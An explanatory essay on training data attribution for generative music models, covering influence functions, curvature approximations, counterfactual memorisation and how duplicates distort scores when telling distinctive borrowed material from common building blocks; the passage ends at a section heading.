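# Telling Distinctive Borrowed Content from Common Building Blocks in Training Data Attribution

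## The question and the terms it needs

Training data attribution is any method that scores a model's training examples by how much each contributed to one of the model's outputs. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017 to explain predictions. Music companies now want to use it to divide licence money among rights holders. In June 2026 Warner Music Group agreed to buy the attribution firm Sureel, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. For payment, and even more for copying disputes, it matters whether an output borrows something distinctive from one source or only uses material found throughout the training data.

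Suppose someone asks a music model for a slow pop ballad and gets eight bars. The chords are C, G, A minor and F, a common pop progression. The melody stays close to that of one recorded song, in places note for note. An attribution tool scores every recording in the training data against the eight bars and ranks that song first.

The model may well have taken the melody from the song, but the tool could also have ranked the song first because of its chords or drum sound, or because that recording ranks near the top for almost any output. Real disputes also combine distinctive and common material. *Copyright Laws Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* describes the record labels' complaint against the music generator Suno, in which the prompt combined "12 bar blues", which is common property, with the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". The labels say the result closely matched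 that song's rhythm and melodic shape.

### Model, loss, gradient, influence

A generative model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers using a collection of examples called the training corpus. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) further trained four music models, with 0.4 to 3.3 billion trainable parameters each, on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. Models of this type convert sound into a string of discrete codes, called tokens, and learn to predict each token from the ones before it.

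The loss measures how badly the model predicted an example. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the example's tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on some examples, moves each parameter a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient entry, and repeats this many times.

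A model's internal structure is hard to interpret, so after training researchers typically cannot say where or how the model holds a given item of training data (*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026). Attribution therefore estimates a training example's influence, which is how much the model's behaviour on a query would change if one removed that example or changed its weight in training. A query is the output, or the part of an output, whose sources somebody wants to find. In the opening case, one would retrain the model without the song and measure how much less probable the eight bars became.

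Doing that for each recording in a large corpus is impractical, so most tools estimate the answer from gradients. Roughly, a song scores high if the parameter changes that improve the model's predictions on the song also improve its predictions on the eight bars. There is also no single correct influence to estimate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, computed influence exactly on a small classifier and found that the ranking of training examples changed with the behaviour they measured, the change they made to the data, and the way they let the model respond.

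The score is also hard to interpret because it is a single number for all eight bars, and their melody, chord progression, rhythm or sounds could each account for it. *TrueMuse* (Yu and Liu, 2026) has separate tests for melody, timbre (the colour of a sound), artist style and patterns that a genre shares, and the performance of existing methods varied a lot across settings. A tool that is good at finding the source of a guitar sound may therefore be unreliable for melodies.

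### Why a similarity search is a different thing

A similarity search converts the query and every training track into lists of numbers, usually with a separate audio encoder, and returns the tracks whose lists are closest to the query's. The search does not have to use the model that produced the music. Some products and papers nevertheless call this "attribution". *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for training data attribution that shows users the training songs most similar to their output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the same word for a retrieval method, but warns that this is not a claim about training influence.

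The two approaches can give different results. Han, Liu and colleagues cite work by Junwei Deng and colleagues on music generation in which, on average, similarity to the output agreed poorly with influence. Some similar tracks had negative influence, meaning that training on them made the output less likely. The same work found agreement on the most influential tracks, which is somewhat reassuring for the opening case, because one would expect the two methods to agree on a near copy of a melody.

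This is less reassuring for the chords, because thousands of tracks may be equally close to the query in harmony. The order of the list then depends on what the encoder happens to register. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, measured this for several encoders. The main direction along which the encoder MERT ranked tracks correlated at 0.90 with timbre and 0.68 with harmony. For CLEWS, an encoder trained to match different versions of the same song, the figures were 0.45 and 0.23. Replacing one encoder with the other can change the list of "sources" even though the music model stays the same.

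Similarity and influence are mathematically closer than this suggests. Li and colleagues show that a similarity score equals the exact influence for one specially constructed update, a single step that increases the model's output on the training example and ignores what the model was supposed to learn from it. This does not justify treating similarity scores as measures of influence, since nobody trains a music model that way.

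A similarity search can find a reproduction in the output of any system, including one whose owner refuses access. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate two claims that attribution has to support: that somebody used a particular track, and that the track's musical characteristics shaped the result. A shared rhythm or harmony cannot prove that somebody used the track, because other tracks in the corpus may have the same one. Proof that somebody used it also doesn't show that its characteristics shaped the result.

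### Memorised content

Memorised content is training material that a model can reproduce because it trained on that material, and not from general patterns. *Probabilistic "Copies"* describes this as the model giving unusually high probability to specific sequences from its training data as a result of training. A high probability for F after C, G and A minor is not unusual, because a competent pop model would give it even with any one song missing from the corpus. A high probability would be unusual for a long, odd melody that occurs in a single recording, because general knowledge of pop would spread the probability over a huge number of alternatives.

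A single model can both copy its training data and generate new content. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reviews evidence that image models reproduce near-exact training pictures and also produce pictures found nowhere in their training data. So showing that a model has memorised some songs does not show whether a particular eight bars of its output were copied.

The evidence suggests that ordinary outputs draw on many sources. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) estimates influence in language models of up to 52 billion parameters. A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence, but the influence of any single sequence was much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. Those were text models and are now old, but if the same holds for music, a song that dominated an eight-bar output would be an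 exception worth investigating.

### Four questions inside one percentage

Public discussion tends to compress all this into percentages. When Sony's researchers published an attribution method for music, the newspaper Nikkei illustrated it with a track that was 30% Beatles and 10% Queen. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) pointed out that the research paper gives scores per track, and that a good deal of further work lies between those and a percentage per artist. Andrew Sanchez, chief executive of the music generator Udio, went further in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*: assigning a percentage of an output to something in the training corpus "just doesn't make sense". Sanchez runs a company that Sony is suing, so this is not a neutral view, but the complaint has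 substance. A figure such as 30% tends to merge the answers to four questions:

- Does the material occur in the training data?
- How many independent works contain it?
- Did a given work influence this output?
- Does the law protect the material?

In the opening case, both the chords and the melody occur in the corpus. The chords occur in an enormous number of independent works, which makes them a common building block, like a stock phrase in prose. The melody, as far as anyone knows, occurs in only one, which makes it distinctive content, meaning material traceable to one or very few independent works. This classification could change if the song's composer had adapted an old hymn that other songwriters also used, because the melody would then no longer be traceable to one recording.

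The song could occur in the corpus without having influenced the output. The model could have reached a similar tune from general patterns it learned, since melodies that move by step and land on the notes of the chord have only so many ways to go over four familiar chords. This explanation becomes less plausible as the shared passage gets longer and stranger. Influence also does not establish that the melody occurs in the corpus, because a recording can affect an output through its drum sound without containing any of the tune.

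Legal protection needs a separate analysis. In *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, McBrearty (2026), a forensic musicologist, observes that a track could score 4% Billy Joel, or much more, and infringe nothing, because the resemblance may lie entirely in material that copyright does not protect. A clean score also does not prove that a track is free of infringement. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) similarly objects to equating memorisation, a technical property of a model, with copying in the legal sense.

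Even careful researchers find it hard to keep the questions apart. Kim and colleagues had three listeners compare generated parts with the training recordings that automatic searches had matched to them. The listeners could label a pair "commonplace" if it shared only something like a stock chord progression. Ten of the 60 parts that CLEWS flagged received this label, so stock material can trigger a search built to recognise compositions. However, the listeners had to decide by asking whether someone who borrowed the shared material for a new piece might be accused of plagiarism. That is a sensible question for a musician, but the answer combines how many works contain the material with its legal status.

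### Three meanings of "common"

The word "common" is similarly ambiguous, because people use it for influence on every query, frequency in the training corpus, and frequency in the wider repertoire.

An example has global influence if it influences almost every query. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists had 50,000 places but contained only 4,869 different images. The images that such methods return are often outliers or mislabelled, so the same few odd images are given as explanations for many unrelated predictions. A mislabelled photograph can appear in the results for many queries even if nothing much like it exists elsewhere in the corpus or in the world. In music, a damaged recording might rank near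 the top for both a ballad and a techno track. If the song in the opening case also ranks high for unrelated queries, its first place is not evidence about the melody.

An element's frequency in a training corpus differs from its frequency in the wider repertoire because someone chose what the corpus contains. MAESTRO, a data set researchers often use to train music models, consists of classical piano performances, so a twelve-bar blues would be rare in it, although the form is a staple of recorded music. Corpus frequency is the right measure for predicting what a model has learned, but repertoire frequency matters more when deciding whether a songwriter could claim an element as distinctive. A search of the training data can badly understate how widespread the element is.

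A distinctive line can also look like a common building block because it has been copied many times. Suppose a text corpus contains 5,000 fan postings of one line from a famous lyric, gathered from lyric sites, forum signatures and video comments. The same corpus contains a stock phrase about a broken heart 300 times, in 300 songs by different writers. A raw count makes the famous line look far more common than the stock phrase. The useful figure is the work count, the number of independent works that contain an element, with copies of one work counted once. It is 1 for the line and 300 for the phrase. Copies also distort influence scores. Removing one posting from training leaves 4,999 others, so each posting can look unimportant even when the lyric as a whole strongly shapes the output.

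Duplicates of this sort are also common in professional music catalogues. Of the 32 reproductions that listeners confirmed for Kim and colleagues, 31 involved a recording that the catalogue held twice, both times from the same rights holder. Most of these pairs arose because a producer's recordings came in first through an intermediary and later under a direct contract. Counting catalogue entries would have given two sources for each recording instead of one.

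## How influence is defined and estimated

A song's influence on the eight bars is defined as how much the model's loss on them rises when the model is retrained without that song, a test called leave-one-out retraining. A rise of 0.1 means the retrained model gives a typical token about 10% less probability. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate this rise from the finished model alone.

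### From removal to a formula

Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Here θ is the full list of parameters, z₁ to zₙ are the training examples, and L(z, θ) is the loss on example z. Every example has weight 1/n in the training objective R(θ). If the weight of a single example z changes by a small amount ε, training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead and produces parameters θ(ε). Then θ(0) is the existing model, and θ(−1/n) is the model trained without z, because subtracting 1/n cancels z's weight.

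At a minimum the gradient is zero. With ∇ for the gradient, this means

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The equation holds for every small ε, so its left-hand side does not change as ε changes. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives

H θ′(0) + ∇L(z) = 0

where θ′(0) is the rate at which the parameters move as z gains weight, and H is the curvature matrix. H has one row and one column per parameter, and its entries are the rates at which each entry of the gradient of R changes as each parameter changes. Solving for the movement gives θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

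The loss on the query q then changes at a rate equal to the dot product of the query's gradient with this movement (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Removing z changes its weight by −1/n, and multiplying the rate by −1/n gives the influence function:

estimated rise in the loss on q after removing z = (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In words, this is query gradient times inverse curvature times training gradient. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives it in this form, then drops the 1/n, which is the same for every example and does not affect the ranking. Koh and Liang's version has the opposite sign because it describes adding weight to a training example. Raw scores from two tools can therefore differ in sign and scale even if both tools identify exactly the same songs as influential.

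The derivation assumes that H is invertible. This fails if some combination of parameters can change without affecting the loss, because the data then do not determine where the parameters would settle. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, since it sets the gradient to zero. Large networks usually violate both assumptions. The common remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to each diagonal entry of H and so penalizes large parameter movements. The formula also extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny change in a training example's weight to the effect of removing the example completely.

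Koh and Liang compared the formula's estimates with the results of retraining. For a simple handwritten-digit classifier trained on 55,000 images, they took the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit and retrained without each one in turn. The estimates closely matched the measured changes. For a small neural network that had not reached a minimum, damped estimates correlated at 0.86 with the measured changes over the 100 most influential images. The second test was fairly easy because retraining started from the already trained parameters and so probably stayed close to the model that the formula describes.

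The formula also works for an example that was never in the corpus. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Anthropic's estimates for language models, defines influence as the effect of adding an example. In a linear estimate, the effects of adding and removing an example differ only in sign. A tool can therefore give a high score to a song that the model was never trained on, so finding out whether the song was in the training data requires a separate check.

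### What the curvature matrix adds

In a music model with two parameters, one might affect only the predictions of the four chords and the other only an unusual leap in the melody. Thousands of songs contain the chords, so moving the chord parameter would raise the loss on all of them, and the curvature in that direction is high, say 100. Hardly any song contains the leap, so the curvature there is 1. If the song and the eight bars both have a gradient of 1 for each parameter, the dot product of their gradients is 1 + 1 = 2, and half of it comes from the chords. Weighting by inverse curvature changes it to 1/100 + 1 = 1.01, and 99% of that comes from the leap.

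Koh and Liang describe the inverse curvature as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal of one example. This term is the closest the formula comes to correcting for common material, but the correction is only partial because a real network does not store chords and melody in separate parameters.

Leaving out curvature can reverse whether a training example appears to help or harm a prediction. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 and recomputed the scores without the curvature term, H⁻¹. Every training image with the same label as the test image looked helpful, and every image with the other label looked harmful. With the full formula, many images with the same label were harmful. The model treated them as so different from the test image that they made the correct answer less likely.

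### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight w shows what happens when many examples share a pattern. The weight is the strength of the model's tendency to produce a certain chord progression. The corpus has n examples of the progression, each with loss ½(w − 1)², which is smallest at w = 1. A penalty of w²/2 pulls w back toward 0, where it would be if no example contained the progression. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) analyses larger models with the same structure, a sum of losses plus a penalty.

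At the minimum, n(w − 1) + w = 0, so w = n/(n+1). With one example, w is 0.5, and with 1,000 examples it is 0.999. Removing one example lowers w by 1/(n(n+1)), to (n−1)/n. This decrease is 0.5 for n = 1 and about 0.000001 for n = 1,000.

For the influence function, each example's gradient at the minimum is w − 1 = −1/(n+1), and the curvature is n + 1, of which n comes from the examples and 1 from the penalty. (The objective is a sum over examples, so there is no factor of 1/n.) The estimated change is the gradient divided by the curvature, or 1/(n+1)² in size. That gives 0.25 for n = 1 and about 0.000001 for n = 1,000. The shared pattern scores low because the model already predicts it well, which makes the gradient small, and because many other examples also constrain w, which makes the curvature large.

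Removing all 1,000 examples lowers w from 0.999 to 0, but the 1,000 estimates add up to only about 0.001, which is too low by a factor of 1,001. More accurate estimates would not fix this. The exact effects of removing each example alone also add up to about 0.001, because each effect is measured with the other 999 examples still present.

So a single source gets a large score, while each example of a shared pattern gets a score near zero, and adding those scores together does not recover the group's effect. This is encouraging for the opening case, because if the chords in the eight bars come from thousands of songs, no individual song should score high because of them.

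A low score is much harder to interpret. Each of 1,000 independent songs with the same progression scores about 0.000001, but so does each of 1,000 copies of one recording, so the score doesn't show how many separate works share the content. A song with no connection to the output also scores about zero.

#### Where the formula underestimates a sole source

For n = 1 the influence function gives half the true effect, because it assumes that the curvature stays at 2, when removing the only example lowers it to 1. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general correction for linear regression, which is to divide the estimate by 1 − h. Here h is the example's leverage, a measure of how much the fit at that point depends on the example itself. In the one-weight model h is 1/(n+1), so the correction doubles the score of a sole source but changes the score of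 one example in 1,000 by only 0.1%. The error is therefore largest for distinctive material. Hu and colleagues also construct a small data set in which the influence function ranks one point first, although removing another point, which has the highest leverage, changes the prediction most.

The error can be much larger than a factor of two. If the penalty is a hundred times weaker, a single example brings w to 0.99, so removing it changes w by 0.99. The influence function estimates a change of only about 0.01, because the model fits the example almost perfectly, which leaves almost no gradient. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Hammoudeh and Lowd that influence functions rank confidently predicted training examples as uninfluential. This is a problem in copying disputes, because a model confidently predicts a song it has memorised.

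#### Removing groups

Most of a group's effect can come from removing its last few members. With 1,000 examples, removing 500 lowers w by only 0.001, twice the sum of their scores. Removing 990 lowers w by 0.09, about 90 times the sum of their scores. Koh and colleagues show that, for copies of a single example, the sum underestimates the effect most when few of the remaining examples push the model in the same direction.

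Their experiments on real data gave better results than this would suggest. They trained simple classifiers on five data sets and, for each, formed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. The rank correlation between a group's summed influence and the measured effect of removing it was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the sums usually underestimated the effect. They also constructed cases where the estimate and the effect had opposite signs, and they could not fully explain why the estimates worked so well on real data. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) describes a constructed case where the group effect is exponentially larger than the sum of the individual effects. Summed scores may therefore rank two catalogues correctly but are a poor basis for dividing money in proportion.

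The amount of data a person supplies is no substitute for an estimate of its influence. In a collection of sentence pairs written by paid contributors, Koh and colleagues estimated that the 35,000 examples from the most prolific contributor made the model worse, and retraining without those examples confirmed this.

Data Shapley, which Deng and colleagues trace to cooperative game theory, produces scores that always sum to the total. It averages an example's contribution over all the subsets of the corpus that the example could join. In the one-weight model, each of the 1,000 examples would get an equal share of 0.999, or about 0.001. The method needs training runs on many subsets, or an approximation to them, and it does not correct for duplicates. If 999 of the examples were copies of one recording, its owner would get 99.9% of the credit for a progression that both works contain.

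### How practical methods replace the curvature matrix

A model with a billion parameters has a curvature matrix with a billion rows and columns, so practical methods avoid building it. Koh and Liang directly approximate the product of the inverse curvature and the query gradient, using a long series of calculations that each take less compute. Most newer methods replace the matrix with something simpler, and the replacement determines how far they discount common material.

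#### Gradient dot product and TracIn

The simplest option is to leave out the curvature and take the dot product of the two gradients. In the two-parameter example, this gives the chords as much weight as the leap. In the one-weight model, a sole source scores about 500 times as high as one of 1,000 examples, compared with about 250,000 times when curvature is included.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which also uses no curvature matrix but follows the whole course of training. In its ideal version, the influence of example z is the total fall in the query's loss over the training steps that use z. The scores of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that this approach measures changes over time with a fixed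 training set, while leave-one-out methods measure the effect of changing the training set.

This solves the problem of sums but makes credit depend on order. Suppose training starts the one-weight model at w = 0, ignores the penalty, and visits identical examples one at a time, with each visit moving w a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. On a query identical to the examples, the first visit lowers the loss by 0.095 and the fiftieth by about 0.000003, so the first example gets more credit only because it came first.

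The practical version avoids this by using checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. At each checkpoint it takes the dot product of the two gradients, multiplies it by η, the step size of training at that point, and adds up the results:

TracIn(z, q) = sum over checkpoints of η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(q)

Identical examples now get identical scores, but the gradients between checkpoints are missing, which may reduce accuracy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Pruthi and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast matched the fuller calculation better than evenly spaced ones, since gradients are small late in training. Using these checkpoints would likely favour common material, because a model probably learns ordinary chord progressions early, while its loss is falling fast.

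Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by giving 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 wrong labels and ranking all the images by each image's influence on itself. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions. This is good evidence that TracIn finds odd examples, but little evidence about whether it finds the source of a particular output.

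#### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) keeps a curvature matrix but simplifies it in three steps. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) examines each step separately.

The first step replaces the true curvature with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature that comes from how the loss depends on the model's outputs and drops the curvature that comes from the outputs being nonlinear in the parameters. The resulting matrix never has negative curvature, and adding damping makes it invertible.

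The second step ignores interactions between layers. The matrix becomes a row of separate blocks, one per layer, and each can be inverted alone.

The third step splits each block into two small matrices. In one layer, an example's gradient is a product of the signals entering the layer and the error signals coming back to it. K-FAC assumes that the two vary independently. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. Because of the independence assumption, K-FAC cannot represent inputs that cause both strong signals and large errors. A rare passage that the model predicts badly could plausibly be such an input.

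EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions in parameter space but measures how much the gradients actually vary along each one. This corrects how much the method shrinks each direction, but not the directions themselves. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC for their language models and found it about as accurate as the older step-by-step calculation, and much faster.

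The evidence on whether the correction matters is mixed. Hong and colleagues, working with small networks trained on 8 × 8 pixel images, found that better curvature estimates consistently gave better influence scores, and that most of the error came from K-FAC's incorrect scaling, which EK-FAC corrects. Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC and EK-FAC in a language model and found that the two methods' rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher. With either method, about 56% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the grammatical pattern under study. A shortcut for processing many queries at once changed the ranking far more, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.75. For large models, implementation details may matter more than the choice between K-FAC and EK-FAC.

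#### TRAK and LoGra

TRAK shortens the gradients before it computes any curvature. Deng and colleagues describe how it works. It treats the model as if its outputs changed in a straight line with the parameters, which removes the same part of the curvature as the Gauss–Newton step. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces millions or billions of entries to some tens of thousands while roughly preserving dot products. The score is

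φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p)

where φ is a shortened gradient, Φ is the table of shortened gradients for all the training examples, and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for z. These are gradients of the model's output, before the loss, and the factor 1 − p supplies the missing link to the loss. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the curvature. It is large in directions that many training gradients share, so its inverse discounts them.

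TRAK usually averages the scores over several trained models, which reduces the effect of chance in each training run. It also leaves out the leverage correction, because its developers found that this had little effect on the final estimates. The effect may well be small on average, but in the one-weight model the correction matters only for examples with few or no equivalents, the ones of interest in a copying dispute. The factor 1 − p also brings back the problem with memorised songs, because it is close to zero when p is close to 1.

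LoGra, short for low-rank gradient projection, combines the two approaches. In each layer, it compresses the incoming signals and the returning error signals separately, which takes much less computation than compressing their product. It then applies a K-FAC-style curvature matrix to the compressed signals. Developers can store the compressed gradients once and reuse them for every new query. However, compression loses some of the curvature information, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether scores computed with all these simplifications still approximate leave-one-out retraining.

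### Which scores keep their size

In their basic forms, the gradient dot product, TracIn, TRAK, K-FAC, EK-FAC and LoGra keep gradient magnitude in the score, so a training example with a large gradient can score high even if that gradient points only roughly in the same direction as the query's. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that this overestimates the influence of outliers with very large gradients. Many tools therefore divide each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine, a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on direction. TrackStar, a method for large language models, does this after applying a curvature correction.

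The one-weight model shows what the division removes. Here the query is the size of w, and a positive score means that the example increased that size.

| How one computes the score | The only example of the pattern | One of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the example and retrain | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Influence function | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Cosine of the two gradients | 1 | 1 |

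With one parameter, two gradients can only point in the same direction or in opposite directions, so the cosine is 1 whether the example is the sole source or one of 1,000. Accounting for curvature does not change this, because the division in the cosine cancels it. The 1,000 dot products add up to 0.999, which happens to match the group effect at this penalty strength. Halving the penalty would halve the sum but leave the group effect almost unchanged.

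In a real model, which has a huge number of directions, a cosine can still show that a song's gradient points the same way as the query's, but not how much the output depends on the song. A method's name does not determine whether its scores include magnitude. Grosse and colleagues' formula for EK-FAC keeps the magnitude, while Sindlinger and colleagues normalise all their scores, including those from K-FAC. A K-FAC score of 0.9 could therefore be a cosine, and a song could have that cosine whether it was the only source of the melody or one of a thousand.

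## What retraining experiments show about rare, duplicated and shared content

An influence function only estimates the effect of removing a training example. For small models, researchers can measure that effect by training many times with and without the example. They find a large effect when the example is the model's only source for something. The effect shrinks when the corpus also contains copies of the example, even though the model then reproduces it more readily.

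### Why models memorise rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers an explanation of why accurate models fit even the oddest examples in their training data. Large collections have a "long tail" of small subgroups, such as a rare bird photographed from an unusual angle, and many of these appear in the training data only once. A model often cannot recognise a subgroup until it has seen at least one member, so if it has seen only one, it has to memorise that example to do well on the next.

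Some one-off examples are mistakes or outliers that no future example will resemble, so memorising them brings no benefit. But a learning algorithm cannot distinguish these from the useful ones, because it sees only one example of each. In Feldman's mathematical model, an algorithm therefore has to memorise both kinds to get close to the best possible accuracy. With 50,000 draws from a typical long-tailed distribution over 50,000 items, about 17% of the draws are items that appear only once. An algorithm that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

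Feldman also defined memorisation in a measurable way, as the probability that a model gives an example its recorded label after training with that example, minus the probability after training without it. Measuring this separately for each of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, needed far fewer runs because they trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Each example is then present for some models and absent for others, so the same set of models can be used to measure every example. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and 4,000 on each of two smaller collections.

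About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training image raised the accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. When the gain was above 40 percentage points, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, so a person could usually see why the training image had such a large effect.

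Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer of the network, which was 720 times faster than full retraining. But on one of the smaller collections, this found only 38 memorised images, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. Most memorisation evidently happens before the last layer, so an attribution method that uses only that layer could miss it.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by suggesting that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features. If that holds for music, an output could combine distinctive material from several recordings, so no single recording would account for all of it.

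### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the definition to text. They wanted to separate the memorisation of rare details from the memorisation of phrases that a model meets everywhere. For a training document z, they define

mem(z) = E[M(A(S), z), S contains z] − E[M(A(S), z), S does not contain z]

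Here S is a random subset of the corpus, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is the share of the document's tokens that this model predicts correctly. E is the average over random subsets and training randomness. If models trained on a document correctly predict 80% of its tokens and models trained without it correctly predict 35%, its counterfactual memorisation is 0.45. The subtraction removes what models can predict without training on the document, such as the chords in the opening case.

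To measure the effect of document z on some other text q, Zhang and colleagues keep the same two groups of models and test them on q:

infl(z → q) = E[M(A(S), q), S contains z] − E[M(A(S), q), S does not contain z]

Setting q equal to z gives the first formula, so mem(z) = infl(z → z). Counterfactual memorisation is therefore an example's influence on itself, or self-influence. It differs slightly from leave-one-out retraining because the rest of the corpus also varies.

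Zhang and colleagues took about 2.1 million documents from each of RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B (Wikipedia). For each collection they trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so any given document was included in the training data for about 100 models and left out for the other 300 or so. The models were small even for the time, with about 112 million parameters, and made 60 passes through their data, far more than large language models do. That much repetition encourages memorisation, so the size of the scores is weak evidence of how much a commercial model memorises.

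The ranking of documents makes sense. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, and a stock options notice from a template the publisher reused for many companies scored 0.04. However, some of the hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not predict them. A low score can therefore mean either that the content is common or that the model never learned it.

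#### Rare does not mean influential

Zhang and colleagues also calculated each training document's largest influence on any document in a validation set of documents that no model trained on. Training documents with low memorisation scores generally had little influence on any validation document, as one would expect if large influence comes from information that no other document supplies.

The reverse did not hold, because the largest influence dropped sharply above a memorisation score of about 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these documents were low-quality text with nothing useful for predicting other documents. In other cases, the validation set may have contained nothing related. So self-influence is a reasonable sign that an example is rare, but it doesn't show that the example affected a particular output. The song in the opening case could have a very high self-influence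 score and still have had no effect on the eight bars.

The pairs with the highest influence were nearly identical texts. A Reuters report about archaeologists had an influence of 0.38 on a second copy of itself in the validation set, while the influence between two differently worded reports of a turkey recall was only 0.04. Some pairs from the same template also had low influence, because many similar training documents shared the effect, although a similarity search would have ranked those pairs high.

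Zhang and colleagues also tested model-generated text, which is closer to the problem of attributing an output. They used their own small models to measure how much RealNews documents influenced 24,576 published outputs of Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on RealNews. The largest influences were about half as large as those on real news articles. This could mean that generated text depends less on single sources, but the sample was small and Grover was trained on many documents that were not in the small models' training data.

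### What near-duplicates do to self-influence

About 38,000 of the RealNews documents had at least one near-duplicate in the training data. Among these, documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorisation scores (a correlation of −0.39), because a model trained without a document may well have been trained on one of its copies. If each model is trained on a random quarter of the corpus and a document has five other copies, the chance of this is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%.

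Zhang and colleagues wanted their measure to ignore repeated text, which is sensible for templates and general knowledge. But the measure would also give a low score to each fan posting of the famous lyric, even though the lyric has a work count of 1.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how far this can mislead. They used 1,500 short question-and-answer records, of which 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 records in five versions each: the original and four copies with one token of the answer replaced. They further trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of the records, and measured each record's influence on every other as the fall in loss.

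| Average for each type of record | Unique | With near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of the model's answer with the true one (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by the second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of the other records, yet the model's answers for them overlapped five times as much with the true answers. Ranking records by self-influence to look for copying would have put the records the model came closest to reproducing at the bottom of the list.

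Meeus and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the whole distribution of influence on a record. A unique record's influence on itself is far above that of any other record. They also plotted a record with near-duplicates, and the five largest influences on it came from the record itself and its four altered versions. The ratio in the last row of the table summarises this pattern, and it also works on duplicates that nobody planted. To test this, they trained 1,000 image classifiers on 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and, among photographs with above-average self-influence, selected the six with the lowest ratios. For each of the six, the most influential other photograph was visibly a near-duplicate. One photograph's near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it, compared with 0.6680 for the photograph itself.

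The ratio can be low whether or not the other influential examples are copies. If 1,000 independently written songs share a chord progression, for example, no one song stands out. Someone still has to listen to the next most influential songs to find out whether they are remasters of one recording or songs by different writers.

### What removing one example cannot tell apart

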